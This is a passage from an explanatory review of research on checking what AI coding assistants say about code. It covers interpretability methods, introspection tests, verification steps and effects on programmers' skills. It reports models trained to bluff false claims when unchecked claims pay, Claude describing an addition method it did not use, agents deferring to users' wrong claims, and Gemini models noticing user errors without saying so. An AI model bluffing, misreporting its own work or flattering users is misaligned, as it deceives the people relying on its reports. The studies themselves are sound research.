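One of the code models had a success rate of 0.735. The ratio is also 0.735 when the rewards are equal, which favours bluffing. If the reward for a confirmed failure is one and a half times the reward for the unchecked answer, the ratio rises to about 1.10 and favours honesty.

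The researchers tested this rule in seven settings, covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. With a ratio below 1, models usually learned to bluff, though a few recovered because they became better at the honest task during training. Rewarding models too heavily for finding bugs caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

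This is good evidence that rewarding an unchecked claim can teach a model to make it falsely. But the models were small, and they were judging programs or solving puzzles, not reporting on their own work. The experiment also doesn't show how companies reward their agents' reports. A model that learns to make false claims doesn't necessarily lose its information about the problem. In one of the logic settings, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after it had learned to give the wrong one.

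## Comparing what the model says with what happens inside it

To compare a model's answer with its internal activity, as Bottman and Oblomkov did, researchers need the list of numbers that the model computes for each token. Each list passes through a stack of layers, which read it and add something to it in turn. The numbers have no obvious meaning, so researchers use several methods to interpret them.

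| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict a fact from the internal numbers | The information is present, but the model may not use it |
| Input attribution | Look for the parts of the input that make an output more likely | The output depends on those parts, but not how |
| Feature tracing | Break the numbers down into features that tend to stand for one concept each, and map how they affect each other | A hypothesis about the steps the model used |
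| Intervention | Change the internal numbers and see whether the output changes | The model uses what the researchers changed |

### Probes on coding agents

A typical probe multiplies each internal number *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total *s* into a probability:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Researchers adjust the probe's weights on examples whose answers they know, without changing the model, and then test the probe on new examples. They keep the probe simple so that it can only extract information already in the model's state, not compute it.

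Suppose a probe could detect from a model's internal state that `mean_active` divides by the total number of users. The model's output might still describe the function as averaging active users' scores, because the process that produces the answer might rely on the function's name instead.

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, two open models, meaning anyone can download their weights. Working as agents, the models made up to ten attempts at each of 1,231 programming tasks, 22,714 sessions in total. The researchers recorded the models' internal state at every fifth token. They also checked whether each version of the code parsed (followed the language's grammar), passed its tests, failed fewer tests than at the start, or broke a test that had passed before.

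They measured success by AUC. If we pick one moment when the code passes its tests and another when it doesn't, the AUC is the probability that the probe gives the passing moment the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For passing the tests, the AUC reached 0.83 with Qwen and about 0.1 less with Laguna. For parsing, it reached 0.78 on one set of tasks but stayed below 0.60 on the other, where over 92% of the code parsed, so the probe had few failures to learn from.

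When the researchers shuffled the labels, the AUC fell to 0.50, so the probes weren't simply fitting noise. But shuffling doesn't rule out less interesting signals. The code always fails at the start of these tasks, so a probe could beat chance just by detecting that a session was far along. The context may also contain the results of tests the agent has just run, which a probe could pick up.

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the code would pass its tests some number of steps later. The table gives approximate AUCs for Laguna.

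| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They conclude that agents represent programs they have yet to write, up to about 25 steps ahead.

In half of all sessions, though, the agent edited the code at most twice, so the program was often unchanged 25 steps later. An internal state that reflected only how easy the task was would also predict later success, even if the model had no plan for the code.

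The study still suggests that an agent's internal state can contain evidence that its code is failing while the agent reports that everything works. How often this happens is unknown, because Silva and colleagues didn't compare the probes' readings with what the agents said. They also state that a probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information. To find out, researchers would have to shift the internal state in the direction the probe reads and see whether the agent's next edit changed.

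### Features linked to correct code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, carried out this kind of intervention on Gemma-2-2b, a small model from 2024. Each of the model's internal numbers usually helps represent many unrelated things, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. They then looked for features whose activity just before the model began writing a short Python program differed between programs that passed their tests and those that failed.

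One feature predicted failures only weakly, with an AUC of about 0.6. The paper calls its F1 score of 0.821 reliable, but when most programs fail, a detector can get a high F1 score by flagging nearly all of them. If 70% of the programs failed, flagging every one would give an F1 score of 0.82. The feature's F1 score rose to 0.986 when the researchers made the model's output more random, probably because more programs failed.

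The interventions used another feature, which was active more often before correct programs. Strengthening it repaired 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. In one repair, a function meant to count the characters in a text had set every count to zero, and the new version counted them correctly. Removing the feature from the model broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature.

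The model clearly uses this feature, but it may need the feature to write any code at all, rather than to tell correct code from incorrect code. Without it, the model often wrote only comments or nothing, and the feature mainly makes spaces, tabs and comment signs more likely.

### Attribution to parts of the prompt

*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeQ, an attribution method for code models. To explain why a model wrote `len` in `len(users)`, CodeQ would start with an empty prompt and try each earlier token alone. It would keep the one that made `len` most likely, then keep adding the next most helpful token until the model predicted `len` again. In the paper's own example, the tokens CodeQ selected to explain an `else` included "if", "Python", "self" and a line break.

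The selected tokens are enough to produce the output, but they may not be necessary, since a different selection might also work. The researchers also had to retrain the model to handle prompts with many tokens missing, so the explanation strictly applies only to the retrained version.

Researchers applied CodeQ to 12,000 pieces of Python generated by codeparrot-small, a model with only 110 million weights, and grouped the tokens CodeQ selected by their role in the code. They conclude that the model relies on shallow cues such as indentation and punctuation far more than on logic. In one set of prompts, CodeQ selected punctuation about 36,600 times per trial and loops about 260 times. But these counts don't adjust for the fact that code contains much more punctuation than loops. The median score was higher for the loop tokens CodeQ selected (0.092) than for the punctuation (0.058).

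The researchers also asked 37 people which tokens were responsible for some of the outputs. For code completion, only about 7% of the tokens picked by either the people or CodeQ were picked by both. CodeQ could still be right, because people may pick the tokens that would justify the output, while CodeQ looks for those that make the model produce it.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Attribution doesn't show the steps between the prompt and the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a replacement model that imitates Claude's calculations with 30 million features, many of which stand for recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they mapped which features activated which others. Because the map describes the replacement model, they then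 changed the same features in Claude itself and checked whether its output changed as the map predicted.

For example, Claude correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the map showed features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, Claude answered Sacramento. A probe might also have found Texas in the internal state, but it couldn't have shown that the answer depended on it.

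For 36 + 59, the map contained two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activating a feature for a total near 92. The other found the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They had also traced the answer within this conversation and found the same features as before. Claude had described a correct way to add the numbers, but not the method it had used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and learned its own method of adding separately, without such examples.

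The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped it for the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Addition features also helped Claude complete the Python line `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27, using 9 as an intermediate result.

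The addition case shows that a model can give a convincing but false account of its own method, though not how often this happens. Claude had given its answer in one word, so it had no written working to refer to. Written steps can match the internal ones. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when Claude wrote out how it found the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed the intermediate step it described. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the tracing showed no sign that it had. The cosine result is weaker evidence because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

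Tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried. It is also slow, since Anthropic reports that a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work, and a coding session can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

### Training models to describe their own computations

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, training them on the results of experiments might make their explanations more faithful. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen3-8B. In one task, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the end, such as "Hint: B". The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. As a control, they trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions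 about Qwen. A second task was to predict the effect of replacing part of Qwen's internal state.

| Model making the prediction | Fully correct about the hint | Fully correct about the internal change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Removing the hint changed the answer in about half of the cases, but without the training Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of them.

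The trained copy's lead over Llama suggests that sharing the weights of the model being described helps. But the copy may have predicted what Qwen would say without the hint by answering the question itself, rather than by examining its own processing. This method would work less well for Llama, which would often give a different answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the same possibility about an earlier study, in which Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model could.

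Singh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision. The models reported those weights accurately, but they may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing the decision as they made it.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report simple internal signals. Researchers can use this task to check what causes the reports. The results do not settle whether models have special access to their own states without such training.

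### Introspection without special training

When a programmer asks "why?" in the same session, the model's stored states could in principle inform its answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed Claude models' states to test whether the models can report on them. Lindsey recorded a model's activity during a request about one word, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to the model's state while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

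Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make the model say "yes" more often.

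Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an assistant about its own code. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's internal state from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text. The second answer was false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

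Some open models hold more information about injected concepts than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default, the model denied that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers contained clear signs of the injection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

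*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this works in Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to the disturbance and suppress others that would make the model answer "no". When the researchers removed the internal direction behind the model's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training one small addition to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points, even for concepts not used in that training, without adding false alarms.

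Detecting an injected concept is easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that open models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept.

Singh and colleagues question whether models detect the injection itself or only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not alter its internal state directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injections in these trials too. When the models could choose between a changed prompt, a changed internal state and no change, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "no change".

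These results count against a strong reading of the open models' successes, but Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports more favourable results. When the visible text stayed the same and only the internal state changed, some components influenced whether and where the model reported a change. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have special access to their own states as mixed.

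Even on the favourable reading, noticing a planted concept is much simpler than identifying why the model wrote a line of code the way it did. None of these introspection experiments asked a model to explain its code.

### What users of closed models can obtain

Probes, feature tracing and interventions require access to a model's internal numbers, and users of a closed model normally get only text. CodeQ also requires a retrained copy of the model. Users can still get a rough form of attribution from removal and renaming tests, but these tests don't show the steps between the input and the output.

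Asking a closed model to look inside itself doesn't help, because the reply is more text and the user has no internal record to check it against. If the provider lets customers train their own version of a model, a user could in principle repeat the hint experiment, since it needs only the model's answers. But for a single question, it is easier to remove the hint and ask again.

Programmers with enough computing power and expertise can apply all of these methods to an open model, but their findings may not carry over to other models. A probe trained on Qwen's internal numbers can't be used on Claude's, and an explanation that is faithful in one model may not be faithful in another.

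## Checking an answer before relying on it

Programmers can't inspect the internal activity of a closed model, but they can check its answer about a program by reading and running the code. The procedure below starts with evidence from the program and uses further answers from models only after that, because they may repeat the first answer's mistake.

| Step | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| 1. Turn the answer into a claim that could be false | An answer too vague to be wrong |
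| 2. Ask for the file and line, and open them | Invented code, or real code that doesn't support the claim |
| 3. Find an input on which two readings differ | A test that would pass under either reading |
| 4. Write down the expected result, then run the code | A false claim about behaviour |
| 5. Ask again in a new session, without hinting at an answer | An answer that echoes the question or the earlier conversation |
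| 6. Give a second model the code or the transcript | A mistake peculiar to the first model |
| 7. Decide whether the risk justifies going on | Too little checking of a dangerous change, or too much of a trivial one |

### From an answer to a prediction

Suppose the assistant says that `mean_active` "averages active users' scores". A testable version of this claim is that the function returns 20 for the four users in the earlier example, one of whom is suspended. Running the function once on those users can refute this prediction.

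Before running anything, the programmer can ask the assistant which lines support its claim. In examples from *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (Arafat, 2025), ChatGPT cited a file that didn't exist, and Code Llama cited lines 800–850 of a file that ended at line 664. A simple program can detect both mistakes. Mistral cited a real file but left out the one that defined the relevant error, and checking that the cited lines exist wouldn't reveal that omission.

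An assistant might support a claim about the average in `mean_active` by citing the line with the comment "skip suspended users". That line exists, but whether the claim is correct depends on the last line, which divides by `len(users)`.

It also helps to open the definitions of any functions the cited line uses. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two proposed repairs to Django, both meant to print years as two digits. A model judged them equivalent because it assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function. But the file being repaired defined its own `format`, which expects a date, so one of the repairs would have crashed.

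The model found this definition when its instructions required it to state its premises, trace each path through the code and give evidence for its conclusion. On 170 difficult pairs of repairs, these instructions raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took 2.8 times as many steps. It still sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, or guessed a library's behaviour from a name.

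The next step is to choose an input that distinguishes the two readings of `mean_active`. One gives *T*/*a* and the other *T*/*n*, where *T* is the total, *a* is the number of active users and *n* is the number of all users. If at least one user is active, these are equal only when *T* is zero or nobody is suspended, so a test with no suspended users would pass under both readings.

Tests written by a model often fail to check a point that the requirements leave open. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) gave three models 40 programming tasks, each with one such point. Of the 600 sets of tests they wrote, 42.7% contained no test that distinguished the two readings of that point. His remedy is to have a model write two throwaway versions of the function that differ only on the open point, run both, and keep an input only if the results differ. Each of the two models he tried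 this with produced a separating input for 92.5% of the tasks. Some of those inputs were unsuitable, for instance because the throwaway versions also differed in some other way, which lowered the share of tasks with a usable input to 85% for one model and 90% for the other.

With the prediction of 20 written down, the programmer can run the function:

```python
from types import SimpleNamespace as User

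users = [User(score=10, suspended=False),
         User(score=20, suspended=False),
         User(score=30, suspended=False),
         User(score=40, suspended=True)]

print(mean_active(users))      # 15.0
print(mean_active(users[:3]))  # 20.0
```

The first result is 15, so the claim is false. The second run leaves out the suspended user and returns 20. The total is 60 in both runs, so the results differ only because the divisor changes from 4 to 3.

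Writing the prediction down first makes it harder to explain away an unexpected result, since 15 also looks like a reasonable average for these scores. The programmer should choose at least one input personally. *SWE-Journey* (2026) describes an assistant that became overconfident after its code passed a test on a scenario it had picked itself. Tests that an agent reports as passing are also worth rerunning, as Hu does automatically when an agent sets up a project for his question set.

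### Why reading the code is not enough

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, July 2026) suggests that running the code is worthwhile even when an experienced programmer can read it. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. In an online survey, 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, each saw up to ten short functions with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and decided whether the assertion correctly described what the function returns.

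The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds, and it was no higher when their judgement was right. More experienced programmers did no better than the rest.

One function returns a sorted list of the elements two lists share, without duplicates, but the incorrect assertion kept duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], while the assertion requires [1, 1] and raises an error, so running this example would have exposed the mistake. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, whereas 92% recognised the correct one for the same function.

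Some of the assertions came with an explanatory comment, but even accurate, complete comments didn't improve the programmers' judgements. Comments that left out part of the condition led to significantly worse judgements than complete ones, and also raised the programmers' confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment.

Kaufman and Murali also had ten programmers think aloud as they judged five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that broke it. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to look for a counterexample rather than reread the explanation.

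### Asking again without a hint

A question can suggest its own answer, as in "`mean_active` averages the active users' scores, right?" Asking "What does `mean_active` return for these four users?" leaves the model to work out what the function does.

Some agents accept what the user supplies even when the project contradicts it. In September 2026, Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave coding agents small repositories, had the user insist on something the documentation contradicted, and counted how often each agent went along without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code never did so in six replies, and neither did Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3 in OpenCode, another program for running agents. OpenAI's Codex did so all six times, as did Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode. In Google's own Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.5 Flash went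 along in three of six, so the surrounding software may matter as well as the model. Six replies are too few for a reliable ranking, but the difference between none and all six is unlikely to be due to chance.

A hint can sway the answer even when it is phrased tentatively. Parikh also asked 45 models about choices with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. Adding "right?" to a suggestion raised agreement by up to 32 percentage points in some models and lowered it by as much in others, mostly newer ones. Adding "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45, by an average of 19.6 points. The effect on factual questions about code could be quite different.

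A wrong hint also makes agents worse at repairing code. In *XYEval* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind added to bug reports a plausible but false diagnosis that began with words such as "I think the issue is in". Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on *SWE-bench Verified* fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and GPT-5.5's from 80.5% to 64.0%. Three Gemini models were also given a general warning about misleading suggestions, but it made little difference on these tasks.

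Running tests helped more. Even when the researchers instructed agents always to follow the false suggestion, the agents repaired between 50% and 61% of the bugs, because failed tests led them to correct themselves. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, Gemini models often noticed in their reasoning that the user was wrong, but in 23–34% of those cases, depending on the model, they didn't tell the user. So an assistant may have noticed a problem even if it doesn't mention one.

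Opening a new session removes hints from the earlier conversation, but the benefit is modest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. It wasn't clearly better than a single review in the original session (27.1%). The fresh session found only 27% of the planted errors, so a review that reports no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

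If the new answer differs from the old one, the programmer can run the code to check both. If the answers match, both may still be based on the same misleading function name, and the programmer can test for this by renaming the function and asking again.

### When a second model agrees

A second model should see the code if the claim is about the program, and the transcript if it is about what an agent did. It should not see the first model's answer. It should check claims about an agent's work one at a time, as FaithDetector does.

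Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and their wrong answers always coincide, as they must on a yes-or-no question. Both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They therefore agree 68% of the time, and the chance that an agreed answer is right is

0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%.

If the models make exactly the same errors, they always agree, so the second model adds nothing and the chance that their answer is right stays at 80%. If they share half their errors, both are right 70% of the time and both are wrong 10% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5%. When many different wrong answers are possible, as when the answer is a number, independent errors would seldom match, so agreement would be stronger evidence that the answer is right.

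Different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

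How often two models give the same wrong answer depends heavily on the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for four pairs given difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time.

Versions of a program written separately by coding agents can fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers had independently written the same missile-launch program. This time, coding agents produced 48 versions that passed 200 screening tests. On a million further inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

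Many of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Different agents made this mistake in different programming languages, so comparing their answers would have shown agreement and not revealed the error.

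Combining versions still helped. A single version failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. However, more than half of the single-version failures came from one very poor version, which a vote easily overrules. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference.

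A second opinion is more useful from a different model than from the same model with a new prompt, and more useful still if it includes a counterexample. If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and running the code can often show which.

### Explanations that a computer can run

An assistant could also give its explanation in a form that a computer can check. AutoCodeSherpa does this for bugs. The system, which Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025) present in *AutoCodeSherpa*, starts from a bug report and produces three conditions. If we assume that all scores are positive and at least one user is active, an explanation of the fault in `mean_active` might look like this:

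| Condition | What it describes | For `mean_active` |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which inputs trigger the bug | The list includes a suspended user |
| Infection | What goes wrong inside the program | On the last line, the divisor is larger than the number of active users |
| Output | What an observer sees | The result is lower than the mean over active users |

One agent writes a property-based test, which generates many inputs that meet the input condition and checks each output. Another searches the project for the functions involved, and a third proposes infection conditions for particular lines. The system then runs the program and sends an infection condition back for revision if it is false on an input that triggers the bug, or true in a test unrelated to the bug.

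AutoCodeSherpa produced such a test for 433 of the 500 bugs in *SWE-bench Verified*. The input and output conditions were both correct in 73.4% of these tests, so more than a quarter of the explanations ran but contained a mistake. It also produced infection conditions, 79.7% of which were correct.

The tests can also check proposed repairs. They rejected 105 of 245 incorrect repairs, while the better of two other systems rejected 47. However, the tests also rejected 19 of 151 correct repairs. For over a third of the 140 incorrect repairs that passed, the test checked only whether the program still raised an error, so any repair that suppressed the error would pass. For a similar share, the bug report hadn't fully described the correct behaviour, so the test couldn't check for all of it.

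*Position* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that coding systems should supply a justification with every program they write. People who can't read the code should be able to understand the justification, and it should match both the program and the model's internal process. The paper's example is a server that should accept only .png images. The code checks the file's extension but saves the file even when the check fails. A justification that calls this code safe because it contains a check is false, and automatic program analysis could reveal this.

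The proposal is an untested plan. A computer can compare a justification with what the code does, but a match wouldn't show that the model wrote the code for the stated reason.

### What running the code cannot settle

Code that passes its tests can still fail on other inputs. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 48 programs had passed 200 tests, yet 21 failed on at least one of the million further inputs. Property-based tests cover more cases, but only the kinds their author thought to generate. A test of `mean_active` that always supplies at least one user will not reveal that the function crashes on an empty list.

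Running the code also can't show whether 15 is the result the team wants. No input can distinguish "divide by everyone" from "count suspended users as zero", because both always give the same number.

Nor does the run explain why the assistant predicted 20. That takes the earlier tests with changed names and comments.

### When to stop

Another check is worth making if it takes less time than it saves on average. The average saving is the chance that the check catches an error multiplied by the time needed to undo that error. If a five-minute check has a 10% chance of catching a mistake that would take four hours to undo, it saves an average of 24 minutes. The probabilities are usually guesses, but even a rough estimate shows why asking a third similar model is often not worth the time, because it may well repeat the error that the first two share.

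For a throwaway script or a change that is easy to reverse, opening the cited lines and running one well-chosen input is often enough. If the code deletes data, moves money or controls access, the programmer should also try unusual inputs, run the project's full tests and get a review from someone who knows the system. If `mean_active` helps decide people's bonuses, the programmer has to ask whoever sets the bonus rules whether suspended users belong in the count, because further questions to a model won't settle that.

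## Whether asking leaves the programmer with understanding

A programmer can get a correct answer about `mean_active` without learning much about how it works. Suppose the assistant says the function returns 15 for the four users, and a run confirms this. The programmer now knows the result, but can't explain it without knowing that suspended users count towards the divisor and not the total. Without that knowledge, they could easily write a `median_active` that treats suspended users differently, or miss a later change to the last line of `mean_active`.

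Researchers measure this understanding by quizzing programmers on the code or the library it uses, grading their explanations against a rubric, having them look for planted bugs, or giving them a further task on the same code. The results don't always agree, partly because people can do well on some of these tests from memory.

### Code written alone, built by chat or handed over

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment run from the University of Rostock with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant was given three short Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They wrote one program alone, built another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition and didn't tell participants that a test of understanding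 would follow.

They then planted four bugs in each program the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the bugs without outside help.

| | Written alone | Built with the assistant | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Bugs found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking for bugs | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
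| Seconds per bug, adjusted for experience, task and order | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Participants did much better with code they had built by chat than with code they had never seen, and slightly better again with code they had written themselves. The difference in adjusted time between chat-built code and their own was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). On time alone, the assistant would be well worth using, since it saved ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching. But participants missed one bug in five in the chat-built code, compared with about one in nine in their own.

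Some of that difference may come from memory. Participants said they recognised 59.3% of the bugs they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in the code built with chat. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign will notice a minus sign without working out what the line does.

How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered too. Those whose programs contained more of the model's code took longer per bug, and so did those who had pasted more of the task description into their prompts. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

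Each program in the experiment was a single method, the model was Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, and the bug-finding task took place in the same session. The gap could be larger for big systems or after a few weeks. The experiment also compared ways of producing code, so it doesn't show whether asking questions about existing code helps a programmer understand it.

### When an agent writes the code

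An agent leaves the programmer even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave them at most five lines at a time.

The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they then did worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what one of them was for. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. The two groups did about equally well, however, on questions about how the website would behave if a line changed. The agent's users may have had a fair idea of what the site did without knowing how the code did it.

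Next, all the students added features to their own site, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' analysis, the agent's users started with better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Success on a later task can therefore hide poor understanding if the existing code is good enough.

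The study used one small project and an agent based on GPT-4.1, and a language model wrote the questions for each student. The chatbot was much more restricted than an ordinary assistant, so the comparison is close to one between delegating the code and writing most of it by hand.

People may also read less code when an agent writes it. For *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues recorded 11 students in two 20-minute sessions each, one with GitHub Copilot Chat and one with Cursor's agent. Each student worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar codebase in the other. The researchers noted what the students looked at between prompts.

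| | Chat, unfamiliar code | Chat, own project | Agent, unfamiliar code | Agent, own project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals in which the student read code | 62% | 73% | 34% | 29% |
| Prompts asking how the code works | 23% | 24% | 6% | 0% |

The drop in reading was statistically significant despite the small sample. Students using the agent mostly checked the running app instead, doing so in 83% of intervals, compared with 47% with the other tool. The two tools used different models by default. The researchers had also asked students to let the agent make the changes, so programmers without that instruction might read more.

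Schutz and colleagues also recorded the students' brain activity with an EEG headset. The readings suggested a heavier mental load with the agent, but they were noisy, and one of the four combinations had usable data from only three people. The study didn't test comprehension, so it can't show that the students who read less also understood less.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a link between going back to the code and understanding it. Fifteen graduate students added one feature to an unfamiliar web application without Copilot and then another with it, taking a comprehension test after each. With Copilot they worked faster and their code passed more tests, but their comprehension scores didn't improve significantly, even though they had already spent up to half an hour in the codebase. Students with higher comprehension switched from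 writing code to viewing it 4.7 times as often as the others. Going back to the code may build understanding, or people who understand code may be more inclined to go back to it.

### Which questions went with better scores

Asking questions could build understanding, because a programmer can ask about exactly the point that confuses them, when they need the answer, and keep asking until it makes sense. But a fluent explanation also saves them from working anything out, and they may mistake following the explanation for being able to produce it. That risk should be taken seriously, given the earlier finding that programmers judge incorrect assertions no better than chance while feeling confident.

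The best-known evidence that questions can help comes from a trial at Anthropic, which *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes in full. In the trial, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program handle several jobs at once and that none of them had used before. A random half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

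Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). That is about 15% of the total, although the paper and Anthropic's summary both give the gap as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one for the assistant's users. The assistant's users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

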